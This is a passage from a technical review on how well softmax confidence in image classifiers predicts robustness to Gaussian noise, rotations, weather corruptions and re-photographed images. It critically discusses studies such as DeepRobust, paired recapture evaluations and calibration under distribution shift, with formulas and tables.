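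With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves the order of the confidence scores. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* gives this as the reason calibration doesn't help a system choose which pixels to defer. A fragile prediction that outranks a robust one before scaling still outranks it afterwards.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) makes the same point about guard models, which screen text for unsafe content. Temperature scaling at a fixed threshold of 0.5 can't create or remove a difference in label between a text and its paraphrase. But scaling did change the rate of such differences within a given confidence range, because it moves predictions between ranges. When a prediction drops from 0.98 to 0.88, it leaves the group above 0.9, and any label changes associated with it no longer count toward that group's rate. The group may then look more robust, although no predicted label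 has changed.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, noise can push an image across any of several boundaries. Han and colleagues define average-case robustness as

$$p_\sigma(x) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\Big[\arg\max_i f_i(x + \epsilon) = t\Big],$$

where $f_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $t$ is the class that the network predicts for the unaltered input. Like neighbor consistency, this measure ignores the true label. (Randomized smoothing uses the same kind of probability as the output of a new classifier.) Adversarial robustness asks only whether any nearby change alters the prediction. If 99% of the surroundings of one image keep its label but only 1% of another's do, the adversarial definition counts both as non-robust, whereas average-case robustness separates them.

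For a linear classifier, let $g_i$ be the gap between the logits of the predicted class and class $i$, and let $u_i$ be the gradient of that gap. Each competing class has its own ratio, $z_i = g_i / (\sigma\|u_i\|)$. The multi-class result of Han and colleagues is

$$p_\sigma(x) = \Pr\big[N_i < z_i \ \text{for every } i \neq t\big],$$

where the $N_i$ are standard normal variables, and the correlation between any two of them is the cosine of the angle between the corresponding gradients. The correlations are necessary because the same noise can cross two boundaries at once, and adding the separate probabilities would count it twice.

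A three-class example shows how much the angles matter. Suppose both ratios are 1, so noise crosses each boundary with probability 0.159. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the robustness is 0.841 × 0.841 = 0.708. If they point in the same direction, the noise that crosses one boundary also crosses the other, and the robustness is 0.841. If they point in opposite directions, no noise crosses both, and the robustness is 0.683. All three cases can have the same logits and gradient norms, and any score computed from the logits would then be the same too.

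For a deep network, Han and colleagues replace the linear gradient with the network's gradient at the input. This works well if the margin is close to linear over the range of the noise. A second version averages the gaps and gradients over a few noisy copies, making the linear approximation more accurate over a wider range. Direct sampling needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image to give a stable answer, while the averaged version needed about five. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on an ordinary processor, direct sampling took an hour and 41 minutes, the averaged version 41 seconds, and the single-gradient version 8 seconds.

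### When softmax equals the robustness estimate

The normal probabilities in the multi-class formula are slow to compute when there are many classes, so Han and colleagues also use a simpler approximation:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{-z_i}}, \qquad z_i = \frac{g_i}{\sigma \|u_i\|}$$

Softmax at temperature $T$ has the same form, with $g_i/T$ in place of $z_i$. For a linear classifier, the two are therefore identical if every gradient norm $\|u_i\|$ equals the same number $k$ and $T = \sigma k$. Confidence is then an estimate of robustness, and the temperature corresponds to the amount of noise.

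Deep networks are unlikely to satisfy the conditions. A network normally uses one temperature for all inputs, so $k$ would have to be the same for every image and every competing class. The simpler formula also ignores the angles between the gradients, which would not matter if the gradients were perpendicular. Han and colleagues found that they were far from perpendicular in practice, but the approximation still worked well.

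Even when the conditions hold, softmax confidence equals only the simplified estimate of robustness. In the two-class example with a gradient norm of 10 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the matching temperature of 5 gives a softmax confidence of 0.690, whereas the true robustness is 0.788. Both numbers rise with the margin, so softmax would still rank the images correctly.

### How closely softmax tracks robustness in practice

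Han and colleagues compared softmax probability with average-case robustness for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the averaged version of their estimator and measured the correlation of both the values and the ranks. The correlation was weak for ordinarily trained networks. The two values could still be close at low noise levels, but this was because the noise changed almost no predictions and most images had a high softmax probability, so their closeness is of little use for identifying fragile images.

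They repeated the comparison with networks trained by gradient-norm regularization, which adds a penalty on the gradient to the usual loss:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the network's output change more slowly with the image. Han and colleagues describe the penalty as equivalent to training on an unlimited number of noisy copies of each image. The correlation between softmax and robustness grew with $\lambda$, but they call it mild even for the most robust networks. The penalty also reduced accuracy, from 94% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 60% on CIFAR-100, as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.01.

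One plausible explanation is that the penalty makes gradient norms more equal across images, since it squares the norm and so weighs most on the largest gradients. Merely halving every gradient and every margin would not change the ranking, for the same reason that temperature scaling doesn't. The penalty also makes the margin closer to linear around each image, as the linear formulas assume.

In a different experiment, Han and colleagues took the 25 images with the highest estimated robustness and the 25 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class, 500 images in all. They trained a small convolutional network on 90% of these images to tell the two groups apart, and it classified 92% of the rest correctly. When they formed the groups by highest and lowest softmax probability instead, the same small network, trained on those groups, reached only 58%. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 images, the figures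 were 74% for robustness and 55% for softmax probability.

Han and colleagues conclude that average-case robustness identifies robust and vulnerable images better than softmax does. But their experiment measures how visibly the images at the two extremes of each measure differ. Images with low robustness tended to have neutral colors and an object similar in color to its background, while images with high robustness were brighter and had more contrast. A small network can easily learn to recognize brightness and contrast. Images with low softmax probability may be ambiguous in ways that the network cannot learn to recognize from 450 examples.

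The result is indirect evidence that the two scores differ, since scores that ranked images identically would have produced identical groups. It doesn't show how often a confident prediction is fragile, and the 58% is not a measure of how accurately softmax predicts robustness. The CIFAR-10 test set contained only 50 images, so 58% means 29 correct answers, where guessing would give 25 on average. The weak correlations are more direct evidence that the scores differ.

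Robustness also varied between classes. The CIFAR-10 network was much more robust on frogs than on airplanes, so a fixed confidence threshold could accept more fragile predictions in some classes than in others. Han and colleagues did not find the correlation they had expected between robustness and accuracy.

These results concern Gaussian noise. Han and colleagues show that their formula also covers many other kinds of noise in large images, as long as the noise affects each pixel independently. It doesn't extend to rotation and fog, which change pixels together. The difference could matter particularly for the low-contrast images, because halving a photograph's contrast halves the pixel changes caused by rotation but leaves the added noise the same size. An image that fails under noise because of its low contrast may therefore survive rotation.

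### When confidence ranks robustness well

In the linear two-class case, the margin would rank inputs perfectly by robustness if they were all equally sensitive. In general, the more robust of two inputs is the one with the larger ratio of margin to sensitivity. An input with a larger margin can therefore be less robust, but only if its sensitivity is larger by an even greater factor. If two images have margins of 8 and 2, the first is less robust only if it is more than four times as sensitive as the second. If the margins are 5 and 4, it only has to be more than 1.25 times as sensitive. The margin should therefore distinguish confident predictions from doubtful ones fairly reliably, but do worse among predictions that are about equally confident.

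Asante and colleagues measured how much sensitivity varies across the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, they made one random augmented copy, which might be flipped, shifted or partly erased, and divided the change in the logits by the change in the pixels. After 12 epochs of training, the median sensitivity was 0.22, the 90th percentile 0.42, the 99th percentile 0.66 and the maximum 2.79. So one image in ten was at least 1.9 times as sensitive as the median image. Because each image had only one random copy, some of this spread comes from differences between the augmentations.

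Sensitivity may also vary with the margin and partly offset it. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* examined networks whose features lie close to a decision boundary near the origin of the feature space. The same change to an image moved features near the origin less than features far from it. Measured in pixels, the boundary near the origin was farther away than the boundaries at the sides of a class's region.

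The best evidence that confidence can rank robustness well comes from adversarial training. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if its margins rank inputs in the same order as their true distances to the decision boundary. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance, some cutoff on the margin perfectly separates inputs closer to the boundary than that distance from those farther away.

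They tested 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using an attack to estimate the smallest change to each image that altered its prediction. They compared the ordering of images by margin with the ordering by this estimate using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. At 0.85, ranking by margin puts more than 92% of image pairs in the right order. For these 30 networks, using the margin to detect images whose prediction an attack could change within a standard limit (8/255 per pixel value) gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. For the other two networks, τ was 0.28 and 0.43, and the AUROC was 0.67 and 0.83.

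Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the feature layers scale distances near every image by the same factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. This amounts to equal sensitivity across inputs. An upper limit on sensitivity does not guarantee margin consistency. If the margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, an image 0.1 from the boundary can have a margin of 1 while another 0.4 away has a margin of only 0.5. Both are within the limit, but the image closer to the boundary has the larger margin.

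For the two exceptions, a small network learned to use the features to predict the distance, using 5,000 training images whose distances had been estimated. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62, and the AUROC to 0.88 and 0.94. The features therefore contained information about robustness that the margin didn't.

These networks had been trained to resist small worst-case changes, and the distances measured that same resistance. Neither the high correlations nor the two exceptions therefore show how well confidence ranks predictions by their robustness to rotation or fog in an ordinary network. Kalita and Singh (2026) conclude in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a prediction's stability under mild changes, such as a 2-degree rotation, mostly reflects its confidence. Han and colleagues, however, found only a weak correlation under Gaussian noise.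 How far confidence and robustness differ has to be measured for each network and each kind of variation.

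## Does confidence identify the inputs that fail under natural variation?

To test whether confidence identifies fragile predictions, researchers score each original image, run the network on altered copies, and check whether the images whose copies fail had low scores. Zhong and colleagues did this in the study where they made their claim about confidence estimators. Confidence did badly in their comparison, but much of that result may come from the cutoff they chose. A September 2026 study compares scores without a fixed cutoff and includes only images that the network classifies correctly before alteration.

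### How many images were fragile

Zhong and colleagues trained three convolutional architectures (a ResNet, a Wide ResNet and the older VGG) on each of three datasets. These were CIFAR-10, the house numbers of SVHN, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of clothing. Each image had 50 neighbors, rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 3 pixels. The ranges below cover the three architectures:

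| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy on originals | Average neighbor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 89.0–90.6% | 68.5–75.5% |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 94.5–95.3% | 78.1–81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 93.4–93.6% | 61.1–64.2% |

Neighbor accuracy varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, most images had very high neighbor accuracy, but 42% of test images fell below 0.75 and 20% fell below 0.50. For training images, the figures were almost as high, at 40% and 16%, so training on an image did little to prevent errors on its rotated copies.

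Images that were difficult for one network tended to be difficult for others. Between any two networks trained on the same dataset, neighbor accuracy differed by less than 0.2 for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images. Zhong and colleagues conclude that robustness is largely a property of the image. Shared training data and similar architectures could also explain some of the agreement.

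They also measured where weak points lie in the network's feature space. For each image, they divided its distance to the center of its own class by its distance to the nearest other class center, so a ratio near 1 means the image lies about midway between two classes. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the ratio averaged 0.78 for weak points and 0.59 for strong ones. Images near a class boundary usually have low MSPs, so confidence should contain some information about robustness.

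### Two detectors of weak points

The first detector, DeepRobust-W, predicts robustness from the features of one unaltered image:

1. Run the network on every training image and its 50 neighbors, and label the image weak or strong.
2. Record the features of the unaltered image.
3. Train a small fully connected network to predict the label from those features.
4. In use, run the classifier once on the new image and pass its features to the detector.

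For CIFAR-10, the first step takes 2.5 million extra passes, but only once. After that, the detector costs little more than an ordinary prediction.

Zhong and colleagues judge detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are weak) and recall (the share of weak images that the detector flags). F1 is low if either is low. DeepRobust-W had an average F1 of 76.9% at a neighbor-accuracy cutoff of 0.75 and 61.1% at 0.50. Its highest F1 was 91.4%, for the ResNet on Fashion-MNIST.

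The second detector, DeepRobust-B, doesn't need access to the features. It makes 15 random neighbors of the new image, runs the network on them, and measures how widely the predictions scatter with the Simpson index,

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of predictions that go to class $i$. If five predictions split 2–3 between two classes, the index is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If they split 2–2–1 among three classes, it is 0.36. When all five agree, it is 1. DeepRobust-B flags an image as weak if its index is below a threshold chosen on labeled images. Its average F1 was 96.5% at a cutoff of 0.75 and 72.9% at 0.50.

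The index doesn't use the correct label, which probably explains much of that drop. If 60% of an image's neighbors are classified correctly and the other 40% all go to one wrong class, the index is 0.52. It is also 0.52 if 40% are classified correctly and 60% go to the wrong class. At a cutoff of 0.50, the first image is strong and the second is weak, even though they have the same index. At 0.75 both are weak, so it doesn't matter that their indexes are equal. DeepRobust-B still can't detect an image whose neighbors all receive the same wrong label, but such images must have been rare at this cutoff.

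The 96.5% is less impressive than it looks because DeepRobust-B draws its neighbors from the same rotations and shifts that define a weak point, so it largely repeats the measurement it is supposed to predict. It may even have used some of the same copies, since Zhong and colleagues don't make clear whether they drew the two sets separately. On Fashion-MNIST with VGG, the reported scores imply that it misjudged only about 130 of 10,000 images. Near the cutoff, a share estimated from 15 fresh copies has a standard error of about 0.11, which should produce more mistakes than that unless very few images lie near the cutoff. Even if the copies were drawn separately, the result wouldn't show that scatter under rotation predicts failure in fog.

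DeepRobust-W doesn't have this problem because it uses only the unaltered test image, but it needs the relevant variations in advance to label its training images.

### The comparison with confidence

As a baseline, Zhong and colleagues flagged an image as weak if the network's prediction confidence was below a cutoff, which they describe only as "pre-defined". On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with weak points defined as images with a neighbor accuracy below 0.75, this baseline had an F1 of 37.6%, compared with 79% for DeepRobust-W. Flagging images at random did better than the baseline, with 48.8%.

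However, the confidence baseline flagged far fewer images than the other two methods. It flagged 1,424, of which 1,218 were truly weak, a precision of 86%. DeepRobust-W flagged 4,608 with a precision of 83%. Random selection was set to flag the same number as DeepRobust-W.

The F1 scores reveal how many weak points there were in total. If a detector flags $F$ images, $TP$ of them correctly, and there are $W$ weak images, then

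$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{F + W}.$$

For DeepRobust-W, this gives $W = 2 \times 3{,}844 / 0.79 - 4{,}608$, or about 5,100. About 51% of the 10,000 test images were therefore weak, compared with 86% of the images below the confidence cutoff.

Confidence had a lower F1 than random selection because it flagged only 1,424 images, fewer than a third as many. With 1,424 flags, random selection would have had an F1 of about 22%, and even a perfect detector would have reached only about 44%. Flagging every image in the test set would have given an F1 of 68%. F1 at a single cutoff is therefore a poor measure of how much information a score contains.

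The same pattern appears in all nine networks. In this table, the share of weak images comes from DeepRobust-W's F1 scores, and the cutoff on neighbor accuracy is 0.75:

| Dataset and network | Weak images | Flagged by confidence | Precision | Flagged by DeepRobust-W | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 51% | 1,424 | 86% | 4,608 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 40% | 1,111 | 80% | 3,807 | 76% |
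| CIFAR-10, VGG | 36% | 1,223 | 87% | 3,160 | 70% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 33% | 1,807 | 92% | 9,344 | 73% |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 27% | 1,368 | 90% | 7,205 | 70% |
| SVHN, VGG | 34% | 907 | 93% | 8,581 | 61% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 63% | 439 | 97% | 6,907 | 87% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Wide ResNet | 64% | 504 | 97% | 6,395 | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | 71% | 397 | 99% | 7,579 | 84% |

Confidence had the higher precision every time, but this doesn't show that it is the better detector. Precision normally falls as a detector flags more images, because the added images are less obvious cases. A fair comparison would raise the confidence cutoff until both methods flagged the same number of images.

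For confidence to match DeepRobust-W at 4,608 flags on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, about 2,630 (82%) of the 3,184 images just above the original confidence cutoff would have to be weak. Only 45% of all the images above the cutoff were weak, so confidence would have to keep ranking weak images much better than chance well beyond it. This is possible, but the published counts are not enough to tell. If the share of weak images falls steadily as confidence rises, the counts are compatible with any AUROC from about 0.60 to about 0.91.

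Zhong and colleagues plot ROC curves, which cover every possible threshold, but give no AUROC for confidence. In their discussion, they report AUROCs only for DeepRobust-B (above 0.97 for a neighbor-accuracy cutoff of 0.75 and above 0.87 for 0.50) and claim an advantage only over random selection.

Training DeepRobust-W on more weak points raised its recall on CIFAR-10 from 52% to 70% at the 0.50 cutoff but lowered its precision from 66% to 54%. Moving the confidence cutoff would also have traded precision for recall, without retraining.

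### Fragile predictions above the cutoff

Even allowing for the objection to the F1 comparison, confidence still misses many weak points. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the baseline missed about 3,900 of them. The network misclassified about 1,070 of the original test images. Even if all of those were among the missed weak points, about 2,800 images would remain that the network classified correctly with confidence above the cutoff, but whose neighbor accuracy was below 0.75. That is at least 31% of all correctly classified images.

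Some of these 2,800 predictions may have had only moderate confidence, because 86% of the test images passed the cutoff. Zhong and colleagues don't break the 2,800 down by confidence.

Some of the baseline's high precision came from detecting ordinary errors. Zhong and colleagues attribute the precision to misclassified images with low confidence, which tend to be weak points. At least 148 of the 1,218 weak points detected using confidence must have been original images that were classified correctly, since only 1,070 were misclassified. The true number could be much higher, but the study doesn't report it.

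The training images also matter. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on randomly shifted images, while the SVHN and Fashion-MNIST networks were trained only on plain ones. None of the nine networks was trained on rotated images, so a 30-degree rotation was a distribution shift for all of them as well as a natural variation. It lowered average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by about 30 percentage points.

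The Fashion-MNIST networks had the largest share of weak points, but the confidence cutoff flagged only 4% to 5% of their images. These networks may simply have been confident on familiar upright clothing but poor at classifying rotated clothing. A network trained with rotated images would probably have fewer weak points, and confidence might be better or worse at identifying those that remained. None of the nine networks was trained this way, so we can't tell which from these results.

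### Steering in rain and fog

Zhong and colleagues also tested DeepRobust-W on three networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They evaluated it on 9,427 images from the Udacity driving simulator. Half of each image's neighbors had artificial rain and half had artificial fog. Because the networks output a steering angle rather than a class, they counted an angle as correct if it stayed within a tolerance of three times the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images.

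DeepRobust-W had an F1 of 78.9% on the network called Epoch, 54.1% on NVIDIA's DAVE-2 and 41.7% on Chauffeur, compared with 58.6%, 19.3% and 14.6% for random selection. Its score was highest on Epoch, but it beat flagging every image by a wider margin on Chauffeur. Flagging every image would have scored about 74% on Epoch, where about 59% of the images were weak, and about 28% on Chauffeur, where only about 17% were weak.

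These results show that features can carry information about robustness to weather, but they don't test whether confidence does. Steering networks have no softmax layer, so they have no MSP. Zhong and colleagues could have compared against RIO, which works on numerical outputs, but they didn't.

DeepRobust-B doesn't work here either. Two steering angles are almost never exactly equal, so the Simpson index would be about the same for every image. Zhong and colleagues also consider it impractical for a moving car to test several variations of each image.

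### Photographing the same pictures again

In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask which images a classifier will get wrong when someone photographs them again under different conditions. They provide the missing comparison by ranking correctly classified images by confidence and counting later failures in a way that doesn't depend on one cutoff.

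Wei and colleagues started with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 200 classes. One existing collection contains photographs of these pictures displayed on a screen, taken under 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings. Another contains photographs of printed copies, taken under 162 combinations. They ran 44 classifiers on the originals and the recaptures, using half of the photographs for development and half for evaluation. Most of the classifiers were trained on images paired with text, and the rest were trained with supervised or self-supervised learning.

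The recapture conditions fall into three levels of difficulty, based on the classifiers' average accuracy on the development images. Accuracy was at least 40% in mild conditions, 20% to 40% in severe conditions, and less than 20% in extreme conditions. The mild group contains 44 of the screen conditions and 51 of the print conditions.

For each classifier, they kept only the evaluation images that it classified correctly in their original form, which removes the ordinary errors that complicate the 2021 comparison. They then ranked these images by the risk of failure that each score implied. In the table below, AUROC measures how well each score ranks images that fail as riskier than those that survive. The last two columns show how many of the failures one would find by recapturing only the riskiest 20% of images. All figures are averages over mild conditions.

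| Score | Altered copies per image | AUROC, screen | AUROC, print | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0 | 0.778 | 0.678 | 57.8% | 35.7% |
| Softmax margin | 0 | 0.779 | 0.679 | 57.7% | 35.7% |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.773 | 0.676 | 57.4% | 35.5% |
| Average probability, natural transformations | 18 | 0.791 | 0.688 | 59.6% | 36.6% |
| Share of natural transformations with the same prediction | 18 | 0.648 | 0.558 | 42.3% | 26.4% |
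| Average probability, corruptions | 18 | 0.854 | 0.801 | 67.2% | 44.9% |
| Share of corruptions classified correctly | 18 | 0.823 | 0.755 | 64.8% | 44.1% |

MSP contains information about robustness, even among correct predictions. Random selection would find about 20% of the failures, while selection by MSP found 58% on screens and 36% on prints. Replacing MSP with margin or entropy, which use the same single output, made almost no difference.

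MSP also missed many failures. In mild screen conditions, about 17 of every 100 correctly classified images failed on recapture. Checking the 20 with the lowest MSP would find roughly 10 of them, leaving about 7 failures among the 80 that looked safer. In mild print conditions about 36 of every 100 failed, and the same check would find about 13. (No score could find all 36 with 20 recaptures. The average upper limit for prints was 64% of the failures.)

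### Among the most confident predictions

The low confidence of a few doubtful images can account for much of an overall AUROC. Wei and colleagues therefore split each classifier's correct predictions into three equal groups by MSP and measured the ranking within each group, this time over all recapture conditions:

| Group by MSP | MSP, screen | Corruption average, screen | MSP, print | Corruption average, print |
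|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.683 | 0.771 | 0.581 | 0.676 |
| Middle third | 0.548 | 0.749 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| Highest third | 0.530 | 0.755 | 0.517 | 0.646 |

Within the most confident third of images, MSP ranked failures only slightly better than chance. Some drop in ranking performance is unavoidable, because MSP varies less within a group than across the full set. But the corruption average still separated fragile images from robust ones in this group, so the images did differ in robustness, and those differences were partly predictable even though MSP barely reflected them.

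We would expect this if images differ in sensitivity as well as margin. A system that accepts only its most confident predictions therefore uses MSP in the range where it is least informative about robustness.

### What the altered copies contributed

The corruption average is the classifier's mean probability for the correct class over 18 altered copies of each original. The copies are made with nine kinds of change, including fog, snow, blur, noise and contrast, each at two strengths. The classifier labeled every original correctly, so the correct class is also the predicted one. Averaging over transformed copies is an established way to compute confidence, but here the average is used to predict failures on new photographs rather than on the corruptions themselves, which is a harder test than the one used for DeepRobust-B.

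At a budget of 20%, the corruption average found more failures than MSP for all 44 classifiers on both screens and prints. Adding MSP to the corruption average in a logistic regression changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01 in mild conditions, so MSP provided little information beyond the responses to corruptions.

The score's advantage came from the model's responses to each particular image, and knowing that a class is difficult does not replace testing the image itself. When Wei and colleagues replaced each image's corruption average with that of another image from the same class, the AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 on screens and from about 0.80 to 0.58 on prints.

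MSP needs no altered copies, so it takes less computation than averaging over corruptions. For a fairer comparison, Wei and colleagues also averaged over 18 natural transformations, such as mirroring, small shifts, zooms, brightness changes and rotations of 5 or 10 degrees. With the same number of passes, averaging over corruptions found 7.6 percentage points more failures on screens and 8.3 points more on prints than averaging over natural transformations. A second scoring rule, adapted from A3Rank, also did better with corruptions.

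The natural transformations barely improved on MSP, which fits Kalita and Singh's conclusion that stability under mild changes mostly reflects confidence. But these transformations may have been too weak to do better. On average, the classifiers misclassified 2.0% of the naturally transformed copies, 6.5% of the copies with weaker corruptions, and 13.7% of those with stronger ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of its strength.

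Strength probably also explains the worst result in the table, which came from neighbor consistency, the share of the 18 natural transformations that leave the prediction unchanged. It predicted recapture failures worse than plain MSP. At an error rate of 2.0%, an image averages only about 0.4 wrong predictions across its 18 copies, so most images must have a perfect score and tie with one another. Average probability avoids these ties because it falls before the label changes. High consistency under one set of variations is therefore limited evidence of consistency under another, even though DeepRobust-B's similar measure worked very well on the variations that defined its target.

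Using fewer copies can still help. With one corrupted copy per image, the AUROC varied with the corruption but averaged 0.799 on screens and 0.730 on prints. Both averages are above MSP's, though slightly fewer screen failures were detected with the worst single corruption than with MSP at the 20% budget. Using six random corruptions gave more than 80% of the full set's average gain in failures found.

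### Harsher conditions and open questions

Every score got worse as the recapture conditions became harsher. In severe conditions, MSP had an AUROC of about 0.60 for both screens and prints, while the corruption average had 0.65 for screens and 0.70 for prints. In extreme print conditions, 96% of the images failed, and the two scores, with AUROCs of 0.504 and 0.512, were barely better than chance at separating the few images that didn't fail from the rest.

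Some of the extreme recaptures may not strictly be natural variations, because they might be too dark or too bright for people to recognize. Wei and colleagues state that a human review of the recapture labels is still pending, so the mild conditions provide more reliable evidence.

They also first explored the scores on the evaluation images, which could have favored the corruption average. When they swapped the roles of the two halves of the data, the corruption average had almost the same AUROC advantage over MSP in mild conditions, 0.078 on screens and 0.128 on prints. This check used the same classifiers and the same kinds of recapture, so it doesn't show how the scores would perform with other cameras or on photographs of real objects.

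### Why the images have to be paired

Average accuracy and average confidence can't show whether confident predictions are the ones that fail. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images of the same class and an acceptance threshold of 0.8. The correct class initially has a probability of 0.9 in the first image and 0.6 in the second. After the images change, these fall to 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong class gets the remaining 0.8 in the second image.

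If the image that started at 0.9 is now at 0.6, its prediction is still correct but no longer accepted. If it is now at 0.2, an accepted correct prediction has become an accepted error. The two cases have the same accuracy and the same lists of confidence scores, both before and after the change, so telling them apart requires knowing which altered image came from which original.

Unpaired records of real results leave similar gaps. For one vision transformer and one print condition, Wei and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the classifier accepted 80% of the original development images. From unpaired records, they could establish only that between 17.8% and 26.2% of the evaluation images went from an accepted correct prediction to a rejected correct one. With paired records, the figure was 23.2%, or 116 of 500 images. Only 3 images went from an accepted correct prediction to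 an accepted error.

In this condition, the confidence threshold mostly failed by rejecting correct predictions. The proportions may differ elsewhere, since this is only one classifier and one condition, which they chose by a fixed rule to illustrate the method. Still, the example separates two uses of confidence. The original image's score may not predict whether the classifier will get a new photograph right, but the new photograph's own score may still lead the system to reject the prediction.

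## What happens to confidence when the input itself changes?

A natural reply to the claim by Zhong and colleagues is that a network in use computes a new confidence score for every input. When fog comes down, the system has a score for the foggy picture and no longer depends on the score for the last clear one. Confidence would then only need to fall once the fog arrives and the network starts making mistakes, rather than predict those mistakes in advance.

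A clear picture $x$ has confidence score $s(x)$, and $t(x)$ is a foggy copy of $x$. A forecast uses $s(x)$ to predict whether the network will classify $t(x)$ correctly. An alarm makes the same prediction from $s(t(x))$, which should be easier because this score comes from the picture being classified.

### What an alarm requires

Suppose a system accepts predictions with a confidence above 0.8, and fog lowers the network's accuracy from 90% to 60%. If, on 100 foggy pictures, the 60 correct predictions score 0.95 and the 40 wrong ones score 0.85, the ranking is perfect, but the system accepts them all, including the 40 wrong ones. If all 100 predictions score 0.6 instead, the confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the system rejects them all, including the 60 correct ones.

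A useful alarm therefore needs average confidence to fall along with accuracy, and it needs wrong predictions to end up below right ones.

### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of confidence estimators on shifted inputs. A Google Research post of the same title about the study gives everyday examples of such shifts, including blurry camera lenses, degrading sensors and chest X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data.

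LeNet was trained on MNIST and tested on digits rotated or shifted by increasing amounts. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments used ResNets and 16 kinds of image distortion, each at five strengths. The confidence methods tested included plain maximum softmax probability (MSP), temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks.

On the digits, accuracy fell at much the same rate for every method, but the quality of the probabilities fell at different rates. Ovadia and colleagues measured this quality with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With two classes, an error at confidence 0.98 scores 0.96, while an error at 0.6 scores 0.36. Under shift, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than nearly every other method except plain MSP.

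The best method on strongly shifted digits was stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights during training. It was also the least accurate on ordinary test digits and the least confident overall. Its low confidence may explain part of this result, because a method that is less confident everywhere will look better as accuracy falls. But when its confidence was high, it was right more often than the other methods were at high confidence, which low confidence alone wouldn't produce.

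On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all the methods had similarly low calibration error under mild distortion, and the error grew as the distortion did. Temperature scaling still improved considerably on plain MSP, but dropout and ensembles tended to do better, and ensembles did best under strong distortion. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of fifty. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's size alone doesn't explain its advantage. A plausible explanation is that networks that agree on a clear photograph often disagree on a blurred one, which lowers their average confidence. But ensembles were also the most accurate method under shift, and fewer errors mean less overconfidence at any given level of confidence.

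### Why calibration on clean data doesn't carry over

Calibrating a network on clean images adjusts its scores so that it is right on 90% of the clean images it scores at 0.9, but doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on foggy images. Suppose a two-class network gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 clean images and 1,000 foggy ones, and classifies 900 of the clean images and 600 of the foggy ones correctly. Temperature scaling gives all 2,000 images the same new score because their original scores were equal, so it can't correct the foggy images' scores to 0.6 while leaving the clean images' scores at 0.9. A score of 0.75 would match the average accuracy if both kinds were equally common, but not if the proportion changed.

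A calibrated network stays calibrated if a shift changes only how often each score occurs, so that, for example, the network is still right on 90% of the images it scores at 0.9. Corrupting the images usually changes the accuracy at a given score too.

More recent methods have the same difficulty. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error on CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-100 test images, rose steadily with the severity of the corruption for every method, including the paper's own. Standard corrections fitted after training were often still better than no correction, but they got much worse under severe noise. The choice of method does matter, since *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its training method had a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,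 though that error may still grow as the corruption gets worse.

How far confidence falls also depends on the kind of change. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared corrupted images with images of unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, such as a new breed of dog. For each corruption, it estimated the severity at which a ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on the new subtypes. At that severity, average confidence fell by 17.3 points, compared with 9.9 points on the new subtypes. The study concludes that the network's confidence responds more to visible damage than to novelty.

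New subtypes are not natural variations, but the result suggests that confidence may fall too little when a photograph is rotated, because rotation barely reduces sharpness. If confidence responds mainly to visible damage, rotation may lower it less than fog that causes just as many errors. The study did not test rotation in this way.

### Ranking errors under shift

Most of these results concern the level of confidence. Rabanser and Papernot study the ordering, with a measure that allows for the loss of accuracy. A classifier with accuracy $a$ that accepts a share $c$ of its predictions can be right on at most $\min(1, a/c)$ of them, which it achieves by accepting every correct prediction first. The selective-classification gap is the shortfall from this limit:

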